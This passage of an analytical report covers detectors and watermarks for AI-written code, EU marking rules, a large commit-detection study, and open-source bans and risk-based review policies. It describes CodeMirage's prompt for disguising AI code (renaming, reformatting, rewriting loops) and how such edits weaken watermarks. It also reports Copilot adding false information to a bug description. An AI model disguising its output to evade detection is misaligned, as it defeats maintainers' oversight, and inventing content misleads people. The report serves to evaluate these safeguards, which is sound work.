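| CoDet-M4, retrained on Droid | 51% | 4% |
| DroidDetect, larger model | 92% | 2% |

GPTZero was more likely to flag human-written code than disguised AI code, and the original CoDet-M4 flagged both about equally often, so its flags didn't help distinguish them. DroidDetect did far better because its training included disguised examples. This shows that a detector can learn to recognise a known disguise, but not that DroidDetect would recognise a new one. A contributor with access to the detector can also keep trying disguises until one passes.

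CodeMirage disguised AI-written code with a prompt that anyone could copy. The prompt tells a model to rename variables and functions, change the formatting, rewrite loops and conditions in equivalent forms, and add small redundancies, without changing what the program does. When the disguised code also came from an unfamiliar model, the average F1 across detectors was roughly 0.65 to 0.70. The test used equal numbers of human-written and AI-written files, so a program that flagged every file would score 0.67. Guo and colleagues also measured recall with the false positive rate held to 10% and then to 1%. Recall fell so sharply that they judged all ten detectors impractical where false alarms must be rare.

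Detectors make a different kind of error on mixed code. AICD Bench has a category for human-written code that an AI completed or rewrote. The best detector labelled 58% of this code as fully AI-generated, 39% as mixed and only 2% as purely human. It would be some use under a rule that covers any AI involvement, but little use for checking PicoClaw's three levels, which depend on how much the AI contributed. The same detector also wrongly found some AI involvement in 23% of the human-written samples. Skurla and colleagues likewise found mixed code the hardest category to recognise in the SemEval contest that included it.

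### Watermarks

All these detectors look for traces that a model leaves by accident, whereas a watermark is a trace that the model's provider adds deliberately. Researchers at the University of Maryland proposed the best-known design in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the provider's software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into random-looking sets of "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly raises the probability of the green ones. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can recreate the splits and count the green tokens.

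Text written without the watermark should contain green tokens only as often as chance would produce them. If T is the number of tokens, G the number of green ones, and γ the fraction of the vocabulary that is green at each step, the detector calculates:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The score z is how many standard deviations the green count is above the count expected by chance. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a passage has 200 tokens. Chance would give 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the passage has 130, z is 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high. A provider could therefore set a very low false positive rate in advance, which isn't possible with any detector in the benchmarks on unfamiliar code.

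The method works only where the model has a choice of tokens. If the next token has to be a closing bracket, the software can't replace it with a green token without breaking the program. In the example, the watermark made 65% of tokens green. Suppose the 200 tokens are code, and syntax and convention fix 160 of them, leaving 40 free. About 80 of the fixed tokens will be green by chance, as will 65% of the free ones, or 26, because of the watermark. That makes 106 green tokens and a z of only 0.85, which about one in five unmarked files would reach. The code would need to be 5,000 tokens long to reach 4.24 again, and few changes are that long.

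The detector can do better by ignoring the fixed tokens and counting only the 40 free ones. Of these, 26 are green against an expected 20, which raises z to 1.90. That is still too low to accuse anyone, and the detector also has to identify which tokens were free, usually by running a language model over the code.

Ordinary edits weaken the signal further. Much of what a programmer can freely choose in code is the names of variables and functions, and a development tool can rename one everywhere in a few seconds. If names made up three quarters of the free tokens in the 5,000-token file, renaming them all would reduce z from 4.24 to about 1.06. The loss would be greater in practice, because each split depends on the previous token, so changing a name also changes the split for the token after it. A formatter has a similar effect when it alters line breaks or quotation marks. Many projects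 run one on every change, so a contributor could weaken a watermark without trying. Renaming and reformatting are also the first two instructions in CodeMirage's prompt for disguising code.

A watermark also identifies only the output of models whose providers add one. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

### What EU law requires of providers

Providers have little commercial reason to watermark code, but Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires them to mark some kinds of output. According to the European Commission, providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's page on its guidelines. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that,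 after a 2026 amendment, systems already on the market before that date have a separate deadline for marking. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and adds that the rules apply to US companies whose AI output reaches users in the EU.

The Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the duty, although code is a form of text. William Fry, an Irish law firm, explains that the guidelines treat code as a technical output, not as content that is meant for people and could mislead them. The firm thinks the exclusion probably also covers comments inside the code, but not separate documentation or explanations that the same system writes.

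If that reading is right, an agent's pull request description might need a machine-readable mark even though the code it describes does not. But a short description might also be exempt, since the guidelines exclude short outputs such as captions. A maintainer could see from the mark that AI had been involved, but the contributor could remove it by rewriting the description, and it would not show which lines of code the AI wrote.

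## How detectors perform on real commits

Benchmarks mostly test detectors on whole files, functions and programs. Reviewers more often see commits that change part of an existing file and include a message describing the change. In October 2026, Horikawa and colleagues published a study of 7,837,946 such commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories.

### How the test worked

The researchers chose established projects that had been active since before AI coding assistants appeared. They collected commits from three 15-month periods, but the main test covers only June 2025 to August 2026, when coding agents were in wide use. They counted a commit as an agent's if it came from the account of GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google Jules, or if its message contained the Co-authored-by trailer that Claude Code adds. After removing commits that came from other bots or showed other signs of AI help,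 they counted the rest as human. By this measure, agents wrote 5.9% of the 2.7 million commits in the main test, and most of those came from Claude Code.

The researchers then masked the signatures by deleting attribution lines, vendors' templates and links to tools, and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They also trained and tested the detectors on different repositories, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning patterns specific to one project.

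Two of the detectors appear throughout the results. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and uses 32 measurements of each commit, such as the number of words in the commit message. The TF-IDF detector uses the words and symbols in each commit and gives more weight to those that are rare in other commits.

### What ROC AUC measures

A detector gives each commit a score, and its user picks a threshold above which a commit counts as AI-written. Lowering the threshold catches more AI-written commits but also flags more human ones. The ROC curve plots recall (the share of AI-written commits caught) against the false positive rate (the share of human commits flagged) at every threshold. The area under that curve, the ROC AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI-written commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The AUC is 0.5 for a detector that scores commits at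 random and 1 for one that ranks every AI-written commit above every human one.

The TF-IDF detector scored 0.859 and XGBoost 0.792. On a smaller sample of 4,000 commits, XGBoost scored 0.783, while OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general model that the researchers had not trained for the task, scored 0.802 after seeing 16 examples.

These scores are respectable, but AUC measures how often a detector scores a randomly chosen agent commit above a randomly chosen human one. In the repositories, human commits outnumbered agent commits by about 16 to 1, so even a small false positive rate can lead a detector to flag more human commits than agent commits.

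### Why long messages give agents away

Horikawa and colleagues ran two of the detectors on the commit message alone and on the code alone. They tested CodeBERT, a language model for code, only on the sample of 4,000 commits, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of TF-IDF.

| What the detector sees | AUC, TF-IDF | AUC, CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Message and code | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Message only | 0.859 | 0.852 |
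| Code only | 0.716 | 0.589 |

Adding the code to the message didn't help either detector, mainly because agents write longer messages than humans do. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10, while differences in the code were small. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.789 using only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed, almost the same as with all 32 measurements. Without the message measurements, its AUC fell to 0.645.

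Another test compared each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository and month, in the same programming language, and with a similar message length and change size. For Claude Code, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot remained somewhat easier to recognise, with AUCs of 0.692 for XGBoost and 0.737 for TF-IDF.

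The 0.543 score indicates how little of XGBoost's performance would remain if agents and people wrote messages of similar length. It is not a fairer estimate of performance on ordinary commits, because matching by size removes a real difference between the two groups. A developer can remove much of that difference by telling the agent to write short messages or by writing the message themselves. Someone who carefully explains their own changes looks more like an agent.

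In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found the same pattern in pull requests. With equal numbers of agent and human pull requests and explicit markers removed, a detector reached an F1 score of 0.85 from titles and descriptions but only 0.65 from code.

Code probably provides so little evidence of AI authorship because a commit often contains only a small edit. In *From Tokens to Files*, the strongest of the existing detectors had an AUC of about 0.95 on files that AI wrote from scratch, but 0.647 and 0.565 in two tests where the AI's code was inside a human-written file.

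The difference between human and agent commit messages may also be shrinking. Horikawa and colleagues found that human messages had grown longer since 2020–21. XGBoost scored 0.841 when the human commits came from 2023–24 and 0.792 when they came from 2025–26. People may be writing more like agents, or the later "human" commits may include more unlabelled AI work.

### New agents and later months

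To simulate the release of a new agent, the researchers trained detectors on four agents and tested them on the fifth. They also excluded from the training data any repository where the fifth agent appeared.

| Agent missing from training | AUC, XGBoost | AUC, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |

TF-IDF, the better detector in the main test, did worse here because much of the vocabulary it had learned was specific to the agents in its training data. XGBoost still ranked Claude Code commits above human ones more often than not, but its threshold was so far off that it flagged only 0.5% of the 141,034 Claude Code commits, or about 700. It scored at least 0.893 on Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, but the test had few commits from these agents, including only 75 from Devin.

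Detectors also became less reliable over time even when no new agent appeared. The researchers trained an XGBoost detector on commits from June 2025 and ran it unchanged on each later month. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. One likely cause is a change in how Copilot's work reached the codebase. Copilot often begins a task with a commit called "Initial plan", and the share of its commit messages containing that phrase fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April before recovering.

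For Claude Code, the AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but recall at the original threshold never exceeded 9.1%. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose from 2.8% to 32.0% because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8% over the same months, not because the detector improved.

Retraining helped in some cases. After training on commits up to July 2026, TF-IDF scored 0.801 for Claude Code in August, up from 0.631 with the old training data. XGBoost gained less for Claude Code and showed no clear gain for Copilot. Retraining also requires recent commits known to be AI-written, which Horikawa and colleagues identified by their signatures. A project that wants a detector because its contributors leave no signatures would need another source of examples.

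### What happens with 10,000 commits

At the threshold the researchers chose, TF-IDF had a recall of 0.497 and a precision of 0.332, the highest precision of any detector in the main test. Suppose a company runs it on 10,000 commits with the study's AI share of 5.9%. Agents wrote 590 of them and people 9,410.

The detector flags 49.7% of the 590 agent commits, or about 293. 33.2% of its flags are correct, so it must raise about 883 in total, including about 590 on human commits. (This matches the number of agent commits by coincidence.) The false positive rate is therefore about 6.3% (590 of 9,410 human commits).

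A vendor could make the same result sound excellent by reporting the detector's weighted F1 score of 0.919. This score averages the F1 scores for agent and human commits, weighted by the number of each. Because nearly all the commits are human, a program that never flagged anything would score about 0.912.

Precision would be much higher in a company where AI writes most of the code. The table holds recall and the false positive rate fixed as the AI share changes, but in practice they would probably change too, since such a company would use different tools and have different habits.

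| AI share | AI-written commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Precision | AI share of unflagged commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 293 of 590 | 590 of 9,410 | 33% | 3% |
| 50% | 2,485 of 5,000 | 313 of 5,000 | 89% | 35% |
| 90% | 4,473 of 9,000 | 63 of 1,000 | 99% | 83% |

When AI writes 90% of commits, almost every flag is correct, but the detector is not much more useful. Without running it, the company could assume that any given commit was AI-written and be right nine times in ten. If the detector doesn't flag a commit, the chance that AI wrote it only falls from 90% to 83%, so a company that wants to exempt human-written changes from extra review couldn't rely on the detector to identify them.

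### False alarms that may be correct

Some of the 590 commits counted as wrongly flagged may in fact be AI-written. The study labelled a commit "human" if the researchers recognised no AI signature, and signatures are easy to miss or lose. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searches separately for agents' own accounts, for text in commit messages, and for tags such as "(aider)" that a tool adds to the developer's name. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats agents' accounts and commit markers as a lower bound on AI use. Horikawa and colleagues left out OpenAI's Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits, so some of its work may be among the "human" commits.

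Ghaleb's results suggest that hidden AI work is more common among the commits a detector flags. About 5% of AIDev's supposedly human pull requests contain explicit signs of an agent, which Ghaleb removed before scoring them. Of the 87 pull requests that the detector scored above 0.9, 39.1% had contained those signs.

A small number of unlabelled AI-written commits would change the results considerably. Suppose that agents wrote 5% of the 9,410 "human" commits, or about 470, and that the detector flagged these as often as it flagged the commits labelled as agent-written. About 234 of the 590 apparent false alarms would then be correct detections, which would raise precision from 33% to 60% and lower the false positive rate to 4%.

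That assumption may be too generous, because a developer who removes an agent's trailer may also shorten its message. Horikawa and colleagues similarly note that finding commits whose signatures the researchers masked differs from finding commits whose developers hid their use of AI. The true precision could therefore be well above 33%, but the study can't establish by how much.

### Estimating a total

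A detector that is too inaccurate to judge a single commit may still be useful for estimating a total, because wrong flags and missed commits partly cancel out. The previous section's formula corrects for the rest. It follows from the two sources of the flagged share:

flagged share = recall × AI share + false positive rate × (1 − AI share)

The AI share equals (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate). In the example with 10,000 commits, the detector flagged 8.8%, which overstates the AI share by about half. The formula gives (8.8% − 6.3%) / (49.7% − 6.3%), or about 5.9% using the unrounded rates. This result is correct only because the error rates came from the same data.

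The estimate can be far off if the error rates change. Suppose the company's developers adopt a new agent, which raises the AI share to 50% and lowers recall to 10%, slightly above the best that the unchanged XGBoost detector achieved for Claude Code. The detector would flag about 8.1% of commits. The formula, still using the old recall, would give an AI share of about 4%, so the company would conclude that AI use had fallen even though it had increased more than eightfold.

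Errors in the false positive rate matter most when the AI share is low. If the true rate were 7.3% instead of 6.3%, the estimated AI share would be about 8% when the correct share was 5.9%. A company that measures the rate on commits from before AI assistants could easily make such an error, because human messages have become longer since then.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) used this correction to estimate how much Python code on GitHub was AI-written. Their human-written examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI models were available. For AI-written examples, they had one language model describe each of those functions in English and another write a new function from the description. They ran the resulting detector on code from 80 million commits, which they date to 2018–2024, and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of US contributors'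 Python functions by December 2024.

The version published in *Science* (Daniotti et al., 2026) used a smaller dataset of about 31 million commits by 160,097 developers. It estimated the figure at 29% for the US, 23–24% for France and Germany, and 20% for India.

The detector in the *Science* version had an AUC of 0.96, far higher than any in Horikawa and colleagues' study. Its task was easier because the 2025 version kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, so it rarely had to judge a small edit. Daniotti et al. also tested it on functions like those in its training data. They acknowledge that it was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI. If it missed more AI-written code on GitHub than in the test, the 29% estimate is too low.

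The 29% figure is for the end of 2024, just as the first of the agents in Horikawa and colleagues' study began opening pull requests, so it isn't an estimate of AI use in 2026. Daniotti et al. counted functions that looked AI-written, including code from chatbots and completions, while Horikawa and colleagues counted commits that carried an agent's signature, so the later figure of 5.9% doesn't mean that AI use has fallen.

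The share of code a detector flags can be meaningless without a correction for false positives. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran the detector DetectCodeGPT on eight open-source projects. In one of them, go-github, it flagged 82% of the code in October 2021, when AI coding tools had only just appeared, and 70% in 2025. The researchers warn that the early figures are not evidence of AI use and may reflect false positives. If nearly all the 2021 flags were wrong, the false positive rate was about 82%, and correcting the 2025 figure with that rate would give a negative share of AI-written code.

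### Which uses the error rates permit

Detectors can help a team choose what to review. If reviewers had time to read only 1% of the 10,000 commits, they could take the 100 that XGBoost scored highest and expect about 32 to be AI-written, compared with about six in a random 100. The reviewers would still miss 95% of the AI-written commits, so this wouldn't enforce a rule that every AI-written change needs a senior reviewer. XGBoost's scores also depend mostly on message length and change size, so a team could get much the same list without a detector by counting words and lines.

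Using a detector to audit totals is also reasonable if the auditor measures its error rates on recent commits from the same company and measures them again when developers switch tools. Suppose contributors to a project declare AI use in 5% of commits, but the detector's estimate, corrected for those error rates, is 30%. The project would have good reason to think that many labels were missing, although it wouldn't know whose. It should report the estimate as a range, because small errors in the measured rates can shift it by several points.

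The error rates are too high to justify sanctions against individuals, such as the bans that some projects impose. With a false positive rate of 6.3%, someone who writes 20 commits without AI has about a 73% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because someone who habitually writes long messages would be wrongly flagged repeatedly. A project therefore couldn't treat repeated flags as confirmation of AI use. If a larger share of commits were AI-written, the average flag would be more reliable, but this person's risk of a wrong flag would stay the same.

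Better detectors may reduce this risk. *From Tokens to Files* reports that its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of 19,445 human-written files from repositories created before 2022. The rate was much higher in some programming languages, and it was 17% when the detector judged single lines. Even if a commit detector had a false positive rate of 0.8% and caught half of the agents' work, it would flag about 293 commits by agents and 75 by people among the 10,000, so about one flag in five would be wrong. For maintainers who need to know which commits an agent wrote, Horikawa and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure instead, for example with an automatic check for a trailer.

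## The case for banning AI-written contributions

A ban is the strictest rule based on authorship, and 14.9% of the 281 open-source policies that Hora and colleagues surveyed forbid AI-written code. Most supporters of bans don't expect to catch all of it. They argue that AI-written code takes reviewers more time than it is worth, or that it carries a legal risk no reviewer can remove, so a project should refuse it at the outset.

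### Copyright and the right to submit

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, banned AI-generated contributions in June 2025 and relaxed the rule in December 2026. The version of QEMU's *Code provenance* that contained the ban sets out the legal argument. Contributors to QEMU must sign off under the Developer Certificate of Origin, which they can do honestly only if they understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit. AI models learn from large amounts of code, some under restrictive licences and some under open-source licences that conflict with QEMU's. The legal status of the models' output is unsettled, so a contributor can't know whether they have the right to submit it. QEMU's developers also found it unclear how anyone could meet the certificate's clauses about code based on earlier work or passed on by another person.

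Some of the legal uncertainty has since narrowed. In *docs/devel*, a proposal to relax QEMU's ban, Bonzini (2026) notes that the law seems to be converging on the view that nobody owns a model's output. A model can still reproduce code that someone else owns without the developer noticing, and Bonzini considers this issue unresolved.

The certificate doesn't have to lead to a ban. The Linux kernel uses the same text but accepts AI-written code if a human reviews it and signs off. Daniel Berrangé, who wrote QEMU's ban, delayed it because he feared it went too far in interpreting the certificate, according to the cover letter of QEMU's *docs* patch series.

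The NetBSD operating system project tells developers who commit someone else's code to ask the author whether they wrote all of it and copied none. Unlike a person, a model can't answer those questions reliably. NetBSD therefore presumes that LLM-generated code is "tainted" and bars developers from committing it without written approval from the core team that runs the project. The developer has to justify the code even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

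### Reviewers' time and the appeal of a simple rule

AI reduces the work of writing a patch but not the work of reviewing it. Bonzini thinks it may even make reviewing more work, because a reviewer can no longer assume that the submitter has thought through every line. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, makes a similar complaint about the main repository of the Rust programming language: "Polished technical products no longer indicate effort and understanding." Reviewers used to treat a tidy patch with tests as a sign that its author had put some work into it. Rust's maintainers responded with a policy on how contributors may use LLMs.

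Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, describes a report on QEMU's bug tracker that ran to nearly 4,000 words and came with a test program. After some time reading it, a developer could work out that QEMU shuts down if someone corrupts the data it receives while moving a virtual machine. Bennée still couldn't tell whether this mattered, and thought an expert would have to look. QEMU's ban didn't cover bug reports, but a long AI-written patch can take up a reviewer's time in the same way.

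A ban also spares the project from deciding which AI-written patches are worth reading. The cover letter for QEMU's ban called the policy "simple and strict" and added that "Relaxing policy is easier than tightening it." A ban loses the project some contributions if the legal worry proves unfounded, but a project that accepts AI-written code has to find and remove it, along with anything built on it, if the worry proves justified.

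QEMU's rule still allowed contributors to use AI for research and debugging, as long as none of the output went into the patch, and it exempted conventional tools that make predictable edits.

### Four bans and their status

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, was the first of the four projects below to adopt a ban. Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved* that the Gentoo Council had voted for the ban unanimously on 14 April 2024. It forbids contributing any content created with the help of "Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". The council may reconsider if someone makes the case for a tool without copyright, ethical or quality problems.

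heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* reports Michał Górny's reasons. He said that LLMs are very good at "producing plausible-looking nonsense" and did not trust every contributor to use them well. He also objected to the energy they use, the workers they displace and the spam they produce. Good code or careful review would not answer those ethical objections, so for anyone who shares them a ban makes more sense than a label.

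Gentoo's ban covers only what people contribute to Gentoo itself. Gentoo's *Project:Council/AI policy* still allows the distribution to package programs whose developers used AI, so Gentoo's users can receive AI-written code through those programs.

NetBSD followed in May 2024, when a developer reported in *misc/58260* (2024) that he had added the rule to the project's commit guidelines. QEMU's ban dates from 16 June 2025, according to the change history hosted by OpenBMC.

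Zig's maintainers have a strict no-AI policy and partly blame GitHub for breaches of it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes the maintainers' complaint that GitHub's Copilot turned a user's simple bug description into "a multi-paragraph monologue" and added false information. Zig moved its code from GitHub to Codeberg, a smaller hosting platform, and expected fewer violations there because GitHub had promoted AI features aggressively.

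| Project | Start of the ban | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | 14 April 2024 | On the project's wiki in April 2025 |
| NetBSD | May 2024 | Quoted by Yang and colleagues from policies in force in February 2026 |
| QEMU | 16 June 2025 | Replaced by limited acceptance by 7 December 2026 |
| Zig | Before the move to Codeberg | Among the bans in Hora and colleagues' survey of September 2026 |

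QEMU is the only one of the four known to have changed its rules since those dates, though Gentoo and NetBSD may have too.

### How QEMU relaxed its ban

The first attempt to relax the ban came within three months. In September 2025, Bonzini proposed in *docs/code-provenance* to exempt mechanical changes, where the creative part is deciding what to change, not how to write it. In a broader proposal in May 2026, he argued that a total ban had been easy to maintain while AI output was rarely usable, but had become harder to justify as the tools improved. He said that projects that accepted AI-written code had not run into serious legal trouble, and that companies such as Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. But he added that a community of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract it for a long time.

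Bonzini therefore proposed allowing AI only where QEMU could easily remove the result: tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement in advance. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to letting maintainers make these exceptions. He argued that a maintainer can volunteer to spend time on a difficult patch, but that the whole project should follow the same rule if the aim is to limit the damage from copied code. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to judge that some code was so specific to QEMU that the model could hardly have copied it.

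OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that QEMU lets contributors submit AI-written code under certain conditions, including that they mark it with an `AI-used-for:` trailer and take responsibility for it. QEMU doesn't yet allow large AI-written changes, on which its developers have not agreed. Only humans may write to maintainers or send in changes, though they may use AI to correct their grammar.

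Other projects are divided over bans. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that Libreboot, which makes free startup software for computers, dropped its total ban in November and now tries to reduce AI-written contributions, with exceptions where necessary. Debian's developers rejected a ban in August, according to Pogorelec's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026). In the autumn, however, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS. On 11 November, Open Source Says No, a catalogue of such policies, listed 22 projects with bans, including the browser engine Servo.

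One of those 22, the search engine Meilisearch, forbids AI-generated content only in "external contributions". Copyright alone can't explain why the ban covers only outsiders, because AI-generated code from an employee would carry the same legal risk. Meilisearch may trust its own staff to check what they submit.

### Why projects with the same worries choose differently

Yang and colleagues studied the AI rules of 67 prominent open-source projects (58 repositories and nine wider communities). Starting from the 800 most-starred GitHub repositories, they found 37 projects with explicit rules on AI contributions, then found 30 more by following links from those projects' rules and discussions. Two researchers independently read each project's policies as of February 2026 and assigned the project to one of three orientations based on its main reasoning.

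| Orientation | Projects | What maintainers ask about a contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 14 (20.9%) | Should we consider it at all? |
| Boundaries with accountability | 40 (59.7%) | Has the contributor met our conditions for using AI? |
| Quality first | 13 (19.4%) | Is it good enough to be worth our time, however it was made? |

The researchers' agreement on the orientations, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.742, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about the boundary between the last two groups. The percentages don't show how common each orientation is in open source, because the researchers looked for projects with rules instead of sampling at random. The groups also overlap. Twenty-three projects mixed two kinds of reasoning, and 43% of the "boundaries" group excluded some AI contributions outright, such as fully generated pull requests.

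An organisation's form and field did not reliably predict its orientation. The groups differed instead in how their maintainers understood the problem. On copyright, for example, the maintainers of the video player mpv and the data-transfer tool curl worry about licensing but make the contributor responsible for checking it. QEMU's developers doubted that a contributor could check it at all. If they were right, a contributor's promise would give little assurance, and refusing the code would be safer.

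Projects that mainly worry about reviewers' time have more alternatives to a ban. Oh My Zsh, in the quality-first group, calls review "the bottleneck" but says it is not interested in policing tools. Jaeger, which traces requests through software systems, limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. A maintainer can apply that limit without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

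Developers within one project can disagree sharply about AI-written contributions. A member of the technical committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers then signed a petition for a ban.

### Enforcing a ban without proof

QEMU's ban did not require proof. Maintainers would decline a contribution if AI use was "either known or suspected".

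A maintainer who suspects that AI wrote a patch can ask the contributor, but has to take their word for it. In July 2025 Llorente (2025), an engineer at Red Hat, asked on the mailing list of libvirt, a toolkit for managing virtual machines, how to proceed after sending in a patch with AI-generated code. Llorente suggested submitting a new version with a note that AI had written neither the code nor the tests, and asked whether that would be enough to avoid suspicion. The maintainers could not have confirmed the note from the new patch, and a contributor who had never mentioned AI might not have needed to include one.

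Maintainers also look for signs in the text. Yang and colleagues quote maintainers of the code-checking tool typescript-eslint, who see pull request descriptions that merely restate the code changes, and maintainers of the video app NewPipe, who see long reports that leave out critical information. Behaviour can be more revealing than style. Bennée describes a reporter who filed 120 seemingly valid issues at QEMU within a few minutes, but he found that low-quality AI reports had become harder to identify over time. Long commit messages were the strongest signal in Horikawa and colleagues' tests, but careful human contributors often write them too.

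Some projects let maintainers act on suspicion alone. Under AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that projects can copy, a maintainer who believes that AI generated a contribution may close it without a detailed explanation. The template includes a warning that maintainers "may sometimes get it wrong" and an advance apology to people who acted in good faith. It doesn't regulate the tools that contributors use on their own computers, but it forbids notes about AI use, so contributors can't use one to explain what they did.

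Wrongful accusations are hard to document because a rejected patch rarely contains evidence of how its author worked. The open-tv dispute, in which a contributor denied using AI for more than autocompletion, remains unresolved for that reason. Undisclosed AI code that a project has merged is equally hard to find. Sasha Levin's AI-generated change to the Linux kernel became known only because he mentioned it in a talk. The kernel had no disclosure rule at the time.

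Blocking an account is a more serious step, and the examples in Yang and colleagues' study are mostly punishments for conduct. The data-analysis library pandas may ban people who repeatedly violate its guidelines. CPython, the main implementation of Python, may block people who keep submitting unproductive AI-generated work. The curl project immediately bans anyone who submits a made-up security report, and it only has to show that the report is false to enforce this rule.

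A project can also refuse all outside contributions. The drawing tool tldraw is automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders until GitHub offers better ways to manage them. The project therefore doesn't have to identify AI-written code, but it also turns away people who wrote their own.

### Whom a ban stops

The main objection to bans is that they stop only honest contributors, who obey them, and careless ones, who leave obvious signs. Someone who tidies up an AI's code and doesn't mention it will probably go undetected.

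Supporters can answer that careless contributors cause much of the trouble, so deterring them would help a lot even if others get through. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Zig's maintainers expected fewer violations after their move, but that was only a forecast. The sharp rise in QEMU's bug reports from about March 2026, while its ban was in force, doesn't show that the ban failed, because it applied to code and not to bug reports. A proper test would compare the change in low-quality submissions after a ban with the change over the same period at similar projects without one. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the rules worked or whether maintainers applied them consistently.

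Another reply is that a ban shifts responsibility to whoever breaks it. Maintainers can remove a contributor who conceals AI use for breaking a clear rule, without arguing about the quality of the code. This argument needs little evidence because it follows from the rule itself, but the gain is modest where a sign-off already makes the contributor answerable for the whole patch. Blocking the contributor also leaves any code the project has already merged in place.

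Supporters also say that a ban doesn't need perfect detection. This is a good argument if the aim is to save reviewers' time. A maintainer who closes a doubtful patch saves time whether or not AI wrote it, although a contributor who wrote the patch themselves loses their work. The argument is weaker if the aim is to avoid copyright problems, since every AI-written patch that gets through carries the same legal risk as one submitted openly. The hidden patch is also harder to find later because its contributor won't label it. Under QEMU's new rules, honest contributors leave a trailer that developers can search for if they need to remove the code.

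## The case for basing rules on risk and responsibility instead of authorship

If a faulty change to a payment system charges customers twice, they lose the same amount whether a person or an AI wrote the change. Advocates of risk-based rules would therefore base the level of review on what a change could damage, and hold the person who submits it responsible for the result. The quality-first group of open-source maintainers that Yang and colleagues describe takes a similar view.

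A reviewer often can't tell from a commit who wrote it, but Git lists every file the commit changes, and the contributor can't leave any out. The list doesn't show every effect, since an edit to a shared library can break payment code that the commit doesn't change. But it doesn't depend on a contributor's honesty, a coding tool's settings or a detector's error rates.

### Required reviewers for sensitive files

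The simplest risk-based rule is a list of sensitive files and the people who must approve changes to them. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes one version. An administrator writes a file pattern, names a team and sets the number of approvals. When a pull request changes a matching file, nobody can merge it until the team has given that many approvals. GitHub's examples are a review from the data platform team for every `*.sql` file and two reviews from the security team for authentication files. An older feature, CODEOWNERS, lists who owns each part of the codebase, and GitHub requests reviews from those people.

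Lists of sensitive files are crude, and someone has to keep them up to date. Meta once used them during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it stopped most changes to avoid outages. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains that experts chose the files by their own sense of what was risky and had to keep revising the choice. A list also treats an edit to a comment in a sensitive file the same as a rewrite of the file's logic. Meta replaced its lists with a statistical model.

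### Meta's Diff Risk Score

The model produces a Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely a change is to cause a serious incident. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a pull request.) The version in use in 2024 was a logistic regression, a formula that weights about a dozen measurements and converts the total into a probability. The measurements include the size of the change, the number of files it touches, whether earlier changes to those files caused incidents, whether the code belongs to a critical service, and how many changes the author has merged before, but they do not include AI use.

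Abreu and colleagues compared this formula with LLMs they had fine-tuned on past changes. Each LLM takes a change's title, test plan and code as input and outputs 0 or 1, and its probability of outputting 1 is the score. The training data covered about 855,000 changes from January 2022 to May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. The test data covered about 181,000 changes from July to October 2023, with 305 incidents. Meta's engineers investigate each incident to find the change that caused it, so these labels are more reliable than those in most research, which infers the responsible change from a later bug fix.

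The table shows how many of the 305 incidents Meta would have caught by blocking the changes with the highest scores.

| Share of changes blocked | Incidents caught, regression | Incidents caught, best LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

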